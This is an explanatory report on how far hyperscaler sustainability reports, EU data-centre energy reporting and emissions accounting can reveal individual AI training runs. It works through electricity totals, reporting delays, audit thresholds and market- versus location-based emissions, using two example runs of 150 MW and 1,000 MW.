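# What hyperscaler sustainability reports and EU data-centre energy reporting reveal about individual workloads

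## How electricity use becomes a published figure, and how to test what it shows

A data centre is a building that houses computers and the power and cooling equipment that keeps them running. The companies with the largest fleets of data centres, known as hyperscalers (here Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft), publish annual sustainability reports that state their electricity use and the associated greenhouse gas emissions. In the European Union, the Energy Efficiency Directive, Directive (EU) 2023/1791, also requires data-centre operators to report energy use for each site. Germany's Energy Efficiency Act of 2023 (EnEfG) adds further duties.

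Companies and lawmakers set up these records for climate and energy policy, not to track AI, but some of the electricity they cover goes to training runs. A training run is the continuous computation, lasting weeks or months on thousands of chips, that produces one AI model. The largest runs use enough power to matter to a regional grid. An outsider might therefore search the published figures for evidence of whether a run took place, where, or how big it was. How likely they are to find it depends on how the meter readings are processed before publication.

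### Power, energy and two example runs

Power is the rate at which a site uses electricity at a given moment, usually measured for data centres in megawatts (MW), or millions of watts. Energy is power added up over time, so a site that draws 1 MW for an hour uses one megawatt-hour (MWh). A thousand MWh make a gigawatt-hour (GWh), and a thousand GWh make a terawatt-hour (TWh). Most writing about AI hardware gives power, while most sustainability reports give energy, so comparing the two requires knowing how long the power was drawn.

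Every record can be tested against the same two example runs. The smaller draws 150 MW for 90 days (2,160 hours), so it uses 150 × 2,160 = 324,000 MWh, or 324 GWh. The larger draws 1,000 MW, also for 90 days, and uses 2,160 GWh.

Both figures are site power, which covers cooling and electrical losses as well as computers. Power usage effectiveness (PUE), the standard measure of that overhead, is a site's total energy use divided by the energy its computing equipment uses. At a PUE of 1.2, the smaller run's 150 MW leaves 125 MW for computing equipment (IT power); at 1.4 it leaves 107 MW. GPUs, the chips that do the training arithmetic, use about 40% of the power in AI data centres, according to *AI energy use*, a list of findings from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI hardware and models. That would be about 60 MW of the 150.

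Training an AI model keeps a site's hourly average power use high and fairly flat for weeks. Thousands of chips work through one calculation in step, exchange results and start the next step, day and night, because the work doesn't depend on when customers are active. Power use still fluctuates from second to second as the chips alternate between computing and communicating, and it drops when a fault stops the job. Power use from serving a finished model to users (inference) follows demand more closely, with busy and quiet hours.

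In its energy estimate for xAI's Grok 4 model, Epoch AI assumes that average power draw during training is about three quarters of the peak. The 150 MW and 1,000 MW in the example runs are averages, so the equipment would have peak ratings of roughly 200 MW and 1,330 MW. The difference matters when comparing these runs with published estimates, many of which give peak power.

### Where real runs lie

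The Grok 4 estimate closely matches the smaller example. Epoch AI started from 246 million H100-hours, where an H100-hour is one hour's work by one Nvidia H100 chip. It multiplied this by the chip's maximum draw of 700 W, by 2.03 for the other hardware, by a PUE of 1.2 and by the three quarters just mentioned, to get 310 GWh. Most of these factors are well known, but the number of chip-hours is a weak point. Epoch scaled it up from what it knew of the earlier Grok 3, relying largely on public statements by xAI that Epoch calls "often vague".

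EPRI's *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), a white paper that the American electricity research institute wrote with Epoch AI, put the peak power of the largest training runs of August 2025 at 100 to 150 MW each. The top of the range is xAI's Colossus site in Memphis, which had a peak capacity of around 150 MW with its first 100,000 H100s. Epoch AI's table of training power by model lists a lower figure, 110 MW, for Grok 3. Runs of this size are recent, as the table lists 22 MW for Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, released in July 2024, and 19 MW for OpenAI's GPT-4 of 2023. By these estimates, the smaller example, at a steady 150 MW, was slightly larger than the largest runs of mid-2025.

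The smaller example is probably below the frontier now. Revell (2026), in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*, reports that OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra on more than 100,000 of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell GPUs, but gives no power figure. For a rough estimate, EPRI lists Nvidia's Blackwell B200 chip at 1,000 W, so 100,000 of them need 100 MW. If GPUs take 40% of a site's power, the site peaks at about 250 MW and averages a little under 190 MW, which comes to about 400 GWh over 90 days. The real chip count may be well above 100,000 and the run may not have lasted 90 days, so this only suggests that training GPT-6 Astra used more electricity than the smaller example.

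The best evidence on the larger example concerns buildings. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), updated in November, estimates current IT power at 1,037 MW for New Carlisle, which Amazon and Anthropic use, 946 MW for xAI's Colossus 2 and 824 MW for OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene. With the peak PUE of 1.2 that Epoch assumes for hyperscalers, New Carlisle could draw about 1,240 MW, and three quarters of that is about 930 MW. The larger example is therefore roughly what the biggest site on the list could sustain for three months if it did nothing else. Epoch notes that its figures show capacity rather than actual draw and that one site may serve many jobs at once, so they don't establish whether anyone has used a site this way. It also expects about one estimate in five to be off by more than a factor of 1.4.

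According to Epoch AI's summary of the white paper, the power used by frontier runs is growing by a factor of 2.2 a year. At that pace, it would rise from 150 MW in August 2025 to 1,000 MW around the end of 2027. EPRI itself projects 1 to 2 GW per run by 2028.

Ninety days is a reasonable length for a training run, though perhaps a little short. An Epoch researcher, commenting on the LessWrong forum post *Empirical evidence against the longest training run*, wrote that recent large runs, such as Llama 3, often take up to 90 days. EPRI says runs now last more than 100 days and expects their duration to grow by 10 to 20% a year. At 150 MW, each extra ten days adds 36 GWh.

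### From the meter to the yearly total

A utility meter at the edge of a data-centre site records the energy coming in, typically at intervals of 15 minutes to an hour. The smaller example would be easy to see in that record, at least on a site that had been idle, because the load would rise by 150 MW, stay at that level for three months and then fall. The operator also has its own meters, down to individual racks of servers, and its scheduling software logs which customer or team had which machines. Operators keep these readings and logs private, but anyone who could compare them could identify the run, its size and its owner.

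The utility then turns the readings into a bill, usually monthly. A large customer's bill often includes the month's highest power demand, because the utility charges for it, but not the flat profile. Some electricity never appears on a utility bill. According to Epoch AI, Colossus seems to have run mainly on mobile gas turbines while xAI trained Grok 4. A company that generates its own electricity this way records it in its accounts as fuel burned rather than power bought.

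Next, the company's staff add up the electricity use on the year's bills for all its sites. Many companies follow the operational control rule, under which they report the energy used at the sites they run, whoever uses those sites. Space the company rents in someone else's building may have no separate bill, so staff estimate its use. The annual total doesn't show use by month or, if it covers the whole company, by site.

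An outside auditor usually reviews the result before publication. This is commonly a "limited assurance" review, in which the auditor questions staff, checks a sample of the data and states that it found nothing to suggest a material error. A typical threshold for "material" is 5%. For a company that uses 30 TWh a year, that is 1,500 GWh, more than four times the electricity used by the smaller example run. The published total includes the run's electricity, but it could be wrong by more than that amount and still pass the review.

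This process determines the record's resolution, meaning how finely it divides electricity use by time, place and user. The table follows both example runs through the process, assuming a 30-day month and an imaginary company that uses 30 TWh a year.

| Record | Time | Place | Smaller example | Larger example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Site meter | An hour or less | One site | 150 MW for 90 days | 1,000 MW for 90 days |
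| Utility bill | A month | One site | 108 GWh a month | 720 GWh a month |
| Site's yearly total | A year | One site | 324 GWh | 2,160 GWh |
| Company's yearly total | A year | All sites | 1.1% of the total | 7.2% of the total |

The table has no column for the user because there would be little to enter in any row. A utility meter measures electricity for an account, which belongs to whoever runs the building. This gap is serious in AI, where a model's developer often owns none of the machines. OpenAI rents its computing mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*, which estimates that OpenAI was using 1.9 GW at the end of 2025. Under operational-control accounting, the electricity OpenAI uses in a Microsoft building counts as Microsoft's.

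Site-level data may not show a whole training run, because a run can be split across sites. Meta's *Building Prometheus* (2026) describes a planned 1 GW cluster that will span several data-centre buildings in one region, joined by a network that can also link GPUs in different regions. Epoch AI notes that Google DeepMind has already trained models across several campuses. If the smaller example were split equally across four sites, a site-by-site record would show four loads of 37.5 MW, none of which would stand out.

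### Extra electricity, training, or a particular run

A record that includes a run's electricity may still reveal very little about the run. It might show that a site or company used extra electricity, that the electricity went to training, or which run used it. Each of these claims needs evidence that the one before it does not supply, but people tend to move from one to the next without it.

Measuring the extra electricity from a run requires knowing what the figure would have been without it, and in a fast-growing industry that is guesswork. According to Epoch AI's list, the record IT power of a single data centre has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026) mentions that xAI brought a 140 MW data centre online in 122 days. With changes that large, a rise of 324 GWh could have many explanations. If a site was already busy with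 experiments and inference, and its operator cleared them to make room for the run, the yearly total would hardly change.

Showing that the electricity went to training is harder, even for a site known to do nothing but AI. Epoch AI found in 2025 that AI power demand was split roughly equally between training, experiments and inference. Not all of a developer's research computing goes into the models it releases, either. Ostrovsky reports estimates for OpenAI and two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, in which final training runs made up less than a quarter of spending on computing for research and development. The long, flat load of a training run would be a useful clue, but a yearly total doesn't show how power use varied during the year.

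An electricity total also doesn't identify the training run that used it. The same 324 GWh could come from 150 MW for 90 days, 300 MW for 45 days, or three separate runs of 108 GWh each. Identifying the run is harder at big sites. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated that the largest site of December 2025 could complete more than 20 runs of GPT-4's size in a month. Linking a quantity of electricity to a particular model therefore requires other evidence, such as a developer's statement about where and when it trained the model. Epoch's Grok 4 estimate, for example, contains no energy record. Epoch knew the model and the machine from other sources and calculated the electricity from them.

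Energy records are more useful for ruling out claims. A site that used 200 GWh in a year cannot have hosted the whole of the smaller example in that year. If a developer names the site and the months, the site's total sets an upper limit on the size of the run. Even a yearly total works for this check, provided it is for the site rather than the whole company.

### Reporting delay

The reporting delay is the time from the end of a run to the publication of the first figure that includes it. For a yearly record, this is the time left in the reporting year plus the time the company or authority then takes to publish.

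The delay between the end of a run and publication is shortest when the run ends on the last day of the reporting year. For a 90-day run that falls within one year, the delay is longest when the run begins on the first day, because 275 days then remain in the year after it ends. If the report is published 180 days after the year closes, the delay ranges from 180 to 455 days, or about six to fifteen months.

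A run that crosses the year-end is split between two reports. If the smaller example has 45 days on each side, each year's total includes 162 GWh of it. With the same 180 days to publication, the total containing the first half appears 135 days after the run ends, sooner than in the short case above, but the total containing the second half appears 500 days after. The split also makes the run harder to notice, because adding 162 GWh to two consecutive totals looks a lot like ordinary growth. If the whole run fell within one year, it would add 324 GWh to a single total, and the annual figures would jump and then fall back if nothing else changed.

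## Annual company-wide electricity totals

A company's yearly total is the least detailed public record of its electricity use. Microsoft and Google publish recent totals that can be tested. Amazon doesn't publish a total. Meta reports by calendar year, but it is unclear whether its 2025 figure is out yet.

### What the companies publish

Microsoft used 37.03 TWh of electricity in the year to 30 June 2025, according to its *Environmental Data Fact Sheet 2026*. It published the figure on 9 July 2026, more than a year after the period ended. Google used about 43.6 TWh in calendar year 2025 and published its figure on 30 June 2026.

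Several other Google figures are easy to confuse with that one. Ernst & Young's *Independent Accountants’ Review Report* for Alphabet, Google's parent company, gives 44.05 TWh for total energy, which includes fuel, steam, heating and cooling. S&P Global's *Google's search for power sustainability is yielding results, but AI slows progress* (2026) gives 42 TWh for data-centre electricity alone. The trade magazine New Energy World gives 48 TWh for Google's clean-energy production. Total energy exceeds data-centre electricity by about 2 TWh, nearly as much as the larger example run uses, so a comparison between years is valid only if both figures measure the same thing.

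Unlike the other hyperscalers, Amazon gives no figure for electricity use in the data tables of its *2025 Sustainability Report*, which list its carbon footprint by category and its renewable-energy projects by country. Amazon's *2025 Sustainability Reporting Framework Summary* is an index that matches the company's disclosures to common reporting standards. Its entry for energy consumption refers readers to the climate and energy chapter and the data tables, neither of which contains a total in MWh.

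Amazon describes the chapter's figure of 131,000 GWh (131 TWh) as annual carbon-free energy production, so it should not be read as consumption. It may also not be what the projects produced in 2025, because Amazon's portfolio of about 42 GW includes projects still under construction. The whole portfolio would generate 131 TWh a year at an average of 36% of full output. That is already a high rate for a mix made up mostly of solar and wind, so the figure probably describes the finished portfolio.

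Amazon knows its total annual electricity use but does not publish it. The company says it matched 100% of its electricity with renewable energy, and Ernst & Young's *Independent Accountants’ Review Report* on that claim gives the formula for the percentage. The denominator is Amazon's total electricity use for the year.

Outsiders can only estimate Amazon's annual electricity use. S&P Global's *Amazon delivers on green commitments, but emissions rise amid the AI boom* (2026) puts Amazon's self-built IT capacity at more than 7.2 GW in early 2026. Amazon's *2025 Sustainability Report AWS Summary* gives a PUE of 1.14 for its cloud division, Amazon Web Services (AWS), so 7.2 GW of IT power needs about 8.2 GW of site power. At full capacity for a year, that would use 72 TWh. At an average load of 60 to 80%, it would use 43 to 58 TWh, excluding leased data centres and warehouses. Amazon also added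 some of that capacity late in 2025, which lowers the estimate. The range is too wide for even the larger run's 2.16 TWh to make a visible difference.

A published Amazon total would also be harder to interpret than Google's or Microsoft's, because it would include warehouses, shops and electric van charging. Trellis, a sustainability news site, notes that Amazon doesn't report emissions for AWS separately. Supply Chain Dive reported that Amazon attributed the 2025 rise in its emissions from purchased electricity to data centres and to the electrification of vehicles and buildings.

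| Company | Period | Electricity total | Published | Days after the period ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Calendar year 2025 | About 43.6 TWh | 30 June 2026 | 181 |
| Amazon | Calendar year 2025 | None | 1 July 2026 | 182 |
| Microsoft | July 2024 to June 2025 | 37.03 TWh | 9 July 2026 | 374 |

The Amazon date comes from McDonnell (2026), in *Amazon’s rising carbon footprint ‘not a one-year story,’ CSO says*. The three companies published within ten days of each other, but Microsoft's figures were six months older than the other two companies'. For a 90-day run within one reporting year, the reporting delay is 181 to 456 days on Google's timetable and 374 to 649 days (about 12 to 21 months) on Microsoft's.

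If a run ended on 30 September 2025 in Google's data centres, its electricity is in the total that Google published nine months later. In Microsoft's data centres, the same run would fall in the year to June 2026. If Microsoft keeps to its timetable, it will publish that year's total in July 2027, 21 months after the run ended. At the growth rate that Epoch AI reports, frontier runs would by then draw about four times as much power.

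### The example runs against ordinary growth

The smaller example run equals 0.9% of Microsoft's annual electricity total and 0.7% of Google's, and the larger equals 5.8% and 5.0%. Both totals are growing quickly, so these shares are not enough to tell whether anyone would notice a run.

Microsoft gives six years of data, enough to test how well an outsider could have predicted each total. The table compares each year's total with two simple forecasts, which assume that the previous year's growth will repeat, either in TWh or as a percentage. A plus sign means that Microsoft used more than the forecast.

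| Year to June | Total (TWh) | Increase (TWh) | Error if the increase repeats (TWh) | Error if the growth rate repeats (TWh) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 10.77 | | | |
| 2021 | 13.62 | 2.85 | | |
| 2022 | 18.15 | 4.53 | +1.68 | +0.93 |
| 2023 | 23.57 | 5.41 | +0.88 | −0.63 |
| 2024 | 29.83 | 6.26 | +0.85 | −0.77 |
| 2025 | 37.03 | 7.20 | +0.93 | −0.73 |

The errors range from 0.63 to 1.68 TWh, roughly two to five times the electricity of the smaller run, so neither method could have shown whether a given year's total included such a run. For the year to June 2026, the two forecasts are 44.2 and 46.0 TWh. Any total between them will look ordinary, and the difference between them is at least five times the electricity of the smaller run.

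Each of Microsoft's annual increases has been larger than the one before, and a forecast that assumes the increase will keep growing by the same amount does better. It would have missed by 0.80 TWh in 2023, but by only 0.03 TWh in 2024 and 0.09 TWh in 2025. The later two errors are well below the smaller run's 0.32 TWh, which might suggest that the total is sensitive enough to reveal that run.

Two good years are weak evidence, though, and Microsoft's regional figures suggest that luck played a part. In North America, the yearly increase rose from 2.82 TWh to 4.30 TWh in 2025. In Europe, the Middle East and Africa, it fell from 2.54 TWh to 1.70 TWh. That fall offset more than half of the North American rise, so the company total grew more steadily than consumption in either region.

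The North American jump also shows that an unexpected rise proves little about individual workloads. Microsoft used about 1.5 TWh more there than it would have if the previous year's increase had repeated. That is enough electricity for four of the smaller runs, or for most of the larger one. But several new data centres filling up with ordinary cloud customers could equally account for it, and the regional table doesn't show which explanation is right.

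A regional figure would reveal more about a run if the company used little other electricity in that region. Microsoft used only 0.66 TWh in Latin America in 2025, up 0.07 TWh from the year before. The smaller run would equal about half of that 0.66 TWh and would be very hard to miss. It would equal 1.6% of the 20.9 TWh Microsoft used in North America.

The larger run's 2.16 TWh is bigger than any of the errors in the table, so it could noticeably raise the company's annual total. But a site that averages about 250 MW all year uses the same amount, and hyperscalers now routinely add capacity on that scale. Amazon added more than 1.2 GW in the last quarter of 2025. An outsider who noticed an extra 2 TWh would reasonably assume that the company had opened another site.

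S&P Global reports that Google's data-centre electricity use rose by 38.4% in 2025, which implies an increase of nearly 12 TWh. Either run would be an even smaller share of this increase, with the larger run at less than a fifth and the smaller at less than 3%.

### Runs that replace other work

So far, the comparison has assumed that a run adds all of its electricity to the total. Often it won't. If the chips would have been busy anyway, the run displaces other work, and the total rises only by the difference:

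added electricity = (power during the run − power the same machines would otherwise have drawn) × hours

The smaller run adds its full 324 GWh if its machines would otherwise have been switched off. If they would have drawn 135 MW on other jobs, it adds 15 MW for 2,160 hours, or 32 GWh. The larger run adds 216 GWh if its machines would otherwise have drawn 900 MW. That is less than the smaller run adds in the first case, and 0.6% of Microsoft's total.

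Displacement is likely wherever chips are scarce, because their owners have a strong incentive to keep them in use. AI developers also have experiments and inference to run, so a cluster would seldom sit idle for long between training runs.

The effect on the company's total also depends on what happens to the displaced jobs. If the company cancels them, the run's electricity use replaces theirs. If it moves them to idle machines at another site, the total rises by the amount they use there. If it postpones them until after the reporting year ends, some of the increase may appear in the next year's total.

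A new site is the easiest case for an outsider, since no earlier work was running there. Even so, the company would probably have used the site for something else if it hadn't trained the model. The total includes all of the run's electricity, but the company might have used much of that electricity anyway.

### Whose total contains a rented run

An outsider looking for a particular developer's run first has to work out which company's total includes it. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all follow the operational control rule. Ernst & Young's *Independent Accountants’ Review Report* on Amazon's emissions gives the company's definition of control as "the authority to introduce and implement operational policies" over an asset or location. Customers who rent computing time do not have this authority, so the electricity they use counts toward Amazon's total.

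Leased buildings usually count too, if the hyperscaler runs the equipment in them. Microsoft includes both the data centres it owns and those it leases. Amazon's boundary, as Ernst & Young set it out, takes in owned, leased and co-located AWS equipment. (A co-location site is a data centre whose owner rents out space to several companies, each with its own machines.)

Google counts electricity for its own computing equipment in leased data centres, but for 2025 it moved emissions from overhead electricity at co-location sites, such as power for cooling, into a separate category for leased assets, according to Ernst & Young. At a PUE of 1.2, the smaller run would use 270 GWh for computing and 54 GWh for overhead. If Google applies the same boundary to its energy total, running it in co-located space would add only the 270 GWh.

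When a hyperscaler buys finished computing time from another cloud company, the rule instead assigns the electricity to the seller's accounts, because the hyperscaler is only a customer. The same 150 MW could therefore be included in a hyperscaler's total or left out, depending on the type of contract.

Because AI developers rent machines, a company's total can also change without any change in the amount of training. If OpenAI moved a steady 150 MW of work from Microsoft's machines to Oracle's, and Microsoft left the freed machines idle, Microsoft's total would fall by up to 1.3 TWh a year. Anyone looking only at Microsoft's total would see a slowdown, even though OpenAI was using as much electricity as before.

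There may be no published company-wide electricity total that covers runs on Amazon's machines. Amazon names Anthropic and OpenAI as customers that run demanding AI workloads on its infrastructure but gives no electricity figure for either. If Amazon has operational control at New Carlisle, which Epoch AI ranks first, even the larger example run could take place there without being counted in any such total.

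### What the AI developers disclose

OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI don't appear to publish their own annual electricity totals. California's climate disclosure law, SB 253, may eventually fill part of this gap. It requires companies that do business in the state and have annual revenue above $1 billion to publish their greenhouse gas emissions every year. OpenAI and Anthropic are well above that threshold, but it is unclear whether either has filed yet.

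Reporting under SB 253 begins in 2026 with scope 1 emissions, which come from fuel a company burns, and scope 2 emissions, which come from energy it buys. Scope 3 emissions, which come from suppliers, customers and other indirect sources, are added in 2027. The law requires companies to report tonnes of emissions rather than MWh, so even a complete filing would not directly show how much electricity a company used.

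The timing matters for AI developers that rent their computing. Under operational control, electricity for rented machines falls in the cloud company's scope 2 and the developer's scope 3. A developer that rents nearly all of its computing could file an accurate scope 2 figure that covers little more than its offices. Emissions from its training runs would appear a year later, in a scope 3 figure that also includes everything else the company buys.

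A filing by xAI would be more informative, if the law applies to it, because the company operates its own data centres in Memphis. The gas it burns in on-site turbines would count as scope 1, and the electricity it buys from the grid as scope 2. The figures would not include warehouses or a large cloud business, but they would still combine a whole year of training and inference.

### Estimates, reviews and restatements

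Each company estimates part of its total. Microsoft fills gaps in its data with standard factors based on a facility's power capacity or floor area. Google uses floor area, according to Ernst & Young. Amazon bases its estimates on electricity spending or on similar facilities. For data centres, Amazon also adjusts for differences in equipment efficiency, according to Ernst & Young.

These methods are reasonable for an annual total, but they can omit a training run's electricity. An estimate based on capacity or floor area is the same whether the machines ran at full load for three months or sat idle. If the smaller run took place in a leased building where the company had no meter data, its electricity might be missing from the total. None of the auditors' letters gives the share of electricity that the company estimated. The very large sites that can host a frontier run probably have good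 metering, so this is mainly a concern for runs spread over many leased buildings.

Deloitte reviewed Microsoft's figures, and Ernst & Young reviewed Google's and Amazon's. Both firms gave only limited assurance, based on reviews they describe as substantially less extensive than a full examination. Deloitte also warned that different but acceptable methods could have produced materially different amounts.

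The letters don't state how large an error would count as material. At the typical threshold of 5%, a material error would be 1.85 TWh for Microsoft and about 2.2 TWh for Google. The smaller run is far below both thresholds. The larger run, at 2.16 TWh, is a little above Microsoft's threshold and a little below Google's, so Google could omit it by mistake and still pass the review.

Each review also has a limited scope. Deloitte reviewed Microsoft's company-wide electricity total for the year to June 2025, but not the totals for earlier years or the regional breakdown. Ernst & Young reviewed Google's total energy figure. It also reviewed Amazon's emissions and renewable-energy percentage, but that percentage depends on an electricity total that isn't public.

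Companies also revise figures for past years. Microsoft recalculates them when a merger, a new method or a correction makes a significant difference, and it starts counting an acquired business in the year after the deal closes. It marks these changes in footnotes. The electricity table in the 2026 fact sheet has no such footnote, but Microsoft recalculated its water figures for every earlier year after finding volumes it had missed.

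Amazon, for example, has raised its figure for 2024 emissions by 1.9%. Energy Connects' *Amazon’s Emissions Climbed 6% in 2024 on Data Center Buildout* (2025) reported the company's original total as 68.25 million tonnes, and Amazon's latest table gives 69.55 million. Almost all of the increase seems to be in scope 3 emissions. Apex, the firm that verified the original figure, recorded these as 50.32 million tonnes, and Amazon now reports 51.62 million.

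Purchased electricity was therefore probably not part of that revision. Electricity totals should also need smaller corrections than scope 3 estimates, because they are based mostly on meters and bills. But if Microsoft did revise its electricity total by 1.9%, the change would be 0.7 TWh, more than twice the smaller run's electricity use. Comparing totals from an old and a new report could create a false jump of that size or hide a real one. It is safer to take every year's total from the latest report, although the auditor reviewed only the most recent year in it.

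## Market-based and location-based emissions

Companies also convert the year's electricity use into tonnes of greenhouse gas. The method comes from the Greenhouse Gas (GHG) Protocol, which publishes the most widely used rules for corporate emissions accounting. Its 2015 guidance covers emissions from purchased energy, known as scope 2. According to GHG Protocol's *Scope 2 Public Consultation Feedback Summary* (2026), the guidance requires a location-based figure, and companies with power contracts or certificates must also report a market-based figure.

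Companies publish market-based and location-based emissions alongside their electricity total, so neither figure can reveal an individual workload sooner than that total does. The emissions figures matter most when a company reports its emissions in tonnes but not its electricity use in MWh.

### The two formulas

Location-based emissions depend on where a company uses electricity:

location-based emissions = sum over all grids of (electricity used on the grid × the grid's average carbon intensity)

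Carbon intensity is the tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent emitted per MWh of electricity (t/MWh). At 0.4 t/MWh, the 324,000 MWh used by the smaller example run produces 129,600 tonnes. The company normally multiplies a whole year's electricity by one annual factor, so the same run adds as many tonnes in January as in July.

Market-based emissions depend on what the company has bought:

market-based emissions = sum over all markets of (electricity under contract × its contracted intensity + remaining electricity × the residual intensity)

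Companies usually prove a purchase with an energy attribute certificate, which shows that a stated source generated one MWh. They can get certificates together with power, typically through a long-term power purchase agreement, or buy them separately as "unbundled" certificates. Microsoft counts electricity matched to renewable purchases as zero emissions. For the rest, it uses published residual factors in Europe, which give the emissions intensity of electricity nobody has claimed, and ordinary grid averages elsewhere.

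Market-based emissions count only the electricity not covered by renewable certificates, so they may bear little relation to a run's total electricity use. If the company behind the smaller run buys 324,000 certificates, one for each MWh it uses, the run's market-based emissions are zero. If it buys 300,000, the remaining 24,000 MWh count as 9,600 tonnes at 0.4 t/MWh. A run a tenth of the size with 8,400 certificates would also have 24,000 MWh uncovered, and so the same market-based emissions.

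### Near zero at any load

Meta's data centres are an extreme case. The table uses figures from Meta's *Environmental Data Index* (2025).

| Year | Data-centre electricity (TWh) | Location-based emissions (million tonnes) | Market-based emissions (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 6.97 | 2.65 | 2,000 |
| 2021 | 9.12 | 2.99 | 2,487 |
| 2022 | 11.17 | 3.82 | 273 |
| 2023 | 14.98 | 5.04 | 733 |
| 2024 | 18.06 | 5.86 | 135 |

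Meta's electricity use grew 2.6-fold in four years while its market-based emissions fell by more than 90%. The 135 tonnes it reported for 2024 all came from minor facilities such as warehouses and network equipment, and it reported zero for every named data centre. Meta could have added the larger example run to any of those data centres, bought 2.16 million more certificates, and still reported zero there.

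Google's operational emissions also diverged from its electricity use in 2025. These emissions, which combine scope 1 with market-based scope 2, fell by 2% (Brandt, 2026, *Read our 11th annual Environmental Report*), while electricity use rose by 37% (ESG Today, *Google Cuts Operational Emissions, But Says Moonshot Climate Goals “Getting Harder”*).

Certificates don't cancel emissions from fuel a company burns itself, which count as scope 1. This could matter because Microsoft is developing at least two data centres that will rely on natural gas, in Texas and West Virginia, according to Axios' *Microsoft's AI boom collides with its climate goals*. An efficient gas plant emits about 0.4 t/MWh, so the smaller run would produce about 130,000 tonnes. Microsoft reported only 170,887 tonnes of scope 1 emissions for the whole company in the year to June 2025. If Microsoft operated the gas plant,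 the run would be far easier to see in scope 1 than in scope 2. If another company operated it and sold Microsoft the power, the emissions would fall under scope 2, and certificates could reduce the market-based figure to zero.

### Microsoft's tenfold rise

A market-based figure can also rise much faster than electricity use. Microsoft's rose 945% in the year to June 2025, from 259,090 to 2,707,428 tonnes, while its electricity use rose 24%. Axios attributes much of the increase to a change in what the company buys. In February 2025, Microsoft stopped buying what it calls "spot" certificates and left them out of that year's accounts. These are unbundled certificates bought under short-term agreements and fully delivered within two years. They usually come from existing projects, so buying them may not lead to new ones.

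Arithmetic supports that explanation. If Microsoft's certificates had covered the same share of its electricity as before, using 24% more electricity would have raised its market-based emissions to about 322,000 tonnes. That rise is less than 3% of the actual increase.

Microsoft breaks the figures down by region, and the regions where emissions rose most were not the ones where electricity use rose most.

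| Region, year to June 2025 | Electricity (TWh) | Location-based (million tonnes) | Location-based t/MWh | Market-based (tonnes) | Market-based, year before (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asia | 5.49 | 3.14 | 0.572 | 2,048,573 | 232,566 |
| Europe, Middle East and Africa | 9.98 | 2.54 | 0.254 | 623,832 | 25,052 |
| Latin America | 0.66 | 0.08 | 0.122 | 33,791 | 147 |
| North America | 20.90 | 6.27 | 0.300 | 1,232 | 1,325 |

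Electricity use in North America rose by 4.30 TWh, twice what the larger example run used, while market-based emissions there fell by 93 tonnes. In Asia, electricity use rose by only 1.12 TWh, but market-based emissions rose almost ninefold. Someone using market-based emissions to locate new AI computing would therefore have wrongly chosen Asia over North America.

Readers can't work out how much of Microsoft's electricity was not covered by renewable energy contracts. The company's energy table lists 34.53 TWh of matched renewable electricity, which leaves 2.49 TWh unmatched. Dividing the 2.71 million tonnes of market-based emissions by 2.49 TWh gives 1.09 t/MWh, more than a typical coal plant emits. Some of the matched electricity probably counts towards Microsoft's company-wide renewable target but doesn't reduce its market-based emissions, because the contracts are in different markets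 from the data centres. Microsoft also reports 100% "direct renewable electricity" for the year, a measure that includes the renewable share of the ordinary grid supply.

### Working back from tonnes to MWh

Location-based emissions are more useful, because anyone who knows the grid factor can reverse the calculation:

electricity used = location-based emissions ÷ the grid's average carbon intensity

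Location-based emissions add no information about a site's electricity use when the company already publishes it in MWh. Meta says it multiplies each site's electricity use by a public factor for the country or region, so dividing emissions by electricity use only recovers that factor. For 2024, Meta reported 666,434 tonnes and 1,585,392 MWh for its Altoona site in Iowa, and 528,913 tonnes and 1,258,239 MWh for its Sarpy site in Nebraska. Both work out to 0.420 t/MWh, presumably because Meta used the same regional factor. The sites in Gallatin, Tennessee, and Huntsville, Alabama, also match each other, at 0.409 t/MWh.

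The calculation helps when a company reports tonnes but no MWh and gets most of its electricity from one grid. A filing by xAI under California's SB 253, which requires companies to follow the GHG Protocol, could be such a case. The Tennessee Valley Authority supplies both Memphis and Gallatin, so 0.409 t/MWh is a reasonable factor for grid power in Memphis. The smaller example run would add about 132,000 tonnes there, and dividing by 0.409 would recover the 324 GWh. A 5% error in the factor would change that figure by only 16 GWh. Applied to the filing's total, the calculation would give all of xAI's grid power for the year, not just the run's.

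The calculation is much less precise for a company spread over many grids. If it reports 10 million tonnes of emissions and an outsider can narrow its average emissions factor to between 0.30 and 0.35 t/MWh, its electricity use could be anywhere from 28.6 to 33.3 TWh. The width of that range is more than twice the larger run's electricity use.

Even the previous year's exact average doesn't give an accurate enough estimate. Microsoft's average was 0.334 t/MWh in the year to June 2024. Dividing the following year's 12.03 million tonnes by that figure gives 36.05 TWh, but Microsoft used 37.03 TWh. The average had fallen by 2.6%, which produced an error three times the electricity of the smaller run.

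Grid factors are also older than the electricity use they are applied to. For the year to June 2025, Microsoft used 2023 factors for the United States and 2022 factors for most countries without a national source on its list. An outsider calculating MWh from reported emissions has to use the same editions, because a newer factor would give the wrong result even if it described the grid better.

Changes in the emission factor can also create misleading trends. Altoona's electricity use fell by 3% from 2020 to 2021, but its location-based emissions fell by 23%. Someone who saw only the emissions figures might have concluded that Meta had shut down part of the site.

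### Moving a run between grids

Location-based emissions also change when a company moves work, even if its total electricity use stays the same. Suppose Microsoft had run the smaller example in Asia instead of in Europe, the Middle East and Africa. At the regional averages in the table, the run's emissions would be:

- Europe, Middle East and Africa: 324,000 × 0.254 = about 82,000 tonnes
- Asia: 324,000 × 0.572 = about 185,000 tonnes

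Without rounding, the difference is about 103,000 tonnes, or 0.9% of Microsoft's location-based total. At the company's average of 0.325 t/MWh, that equals the emissions from 317 GWh. Moving the run would therefore change the location-based total by almost the same amount as adding a second run.

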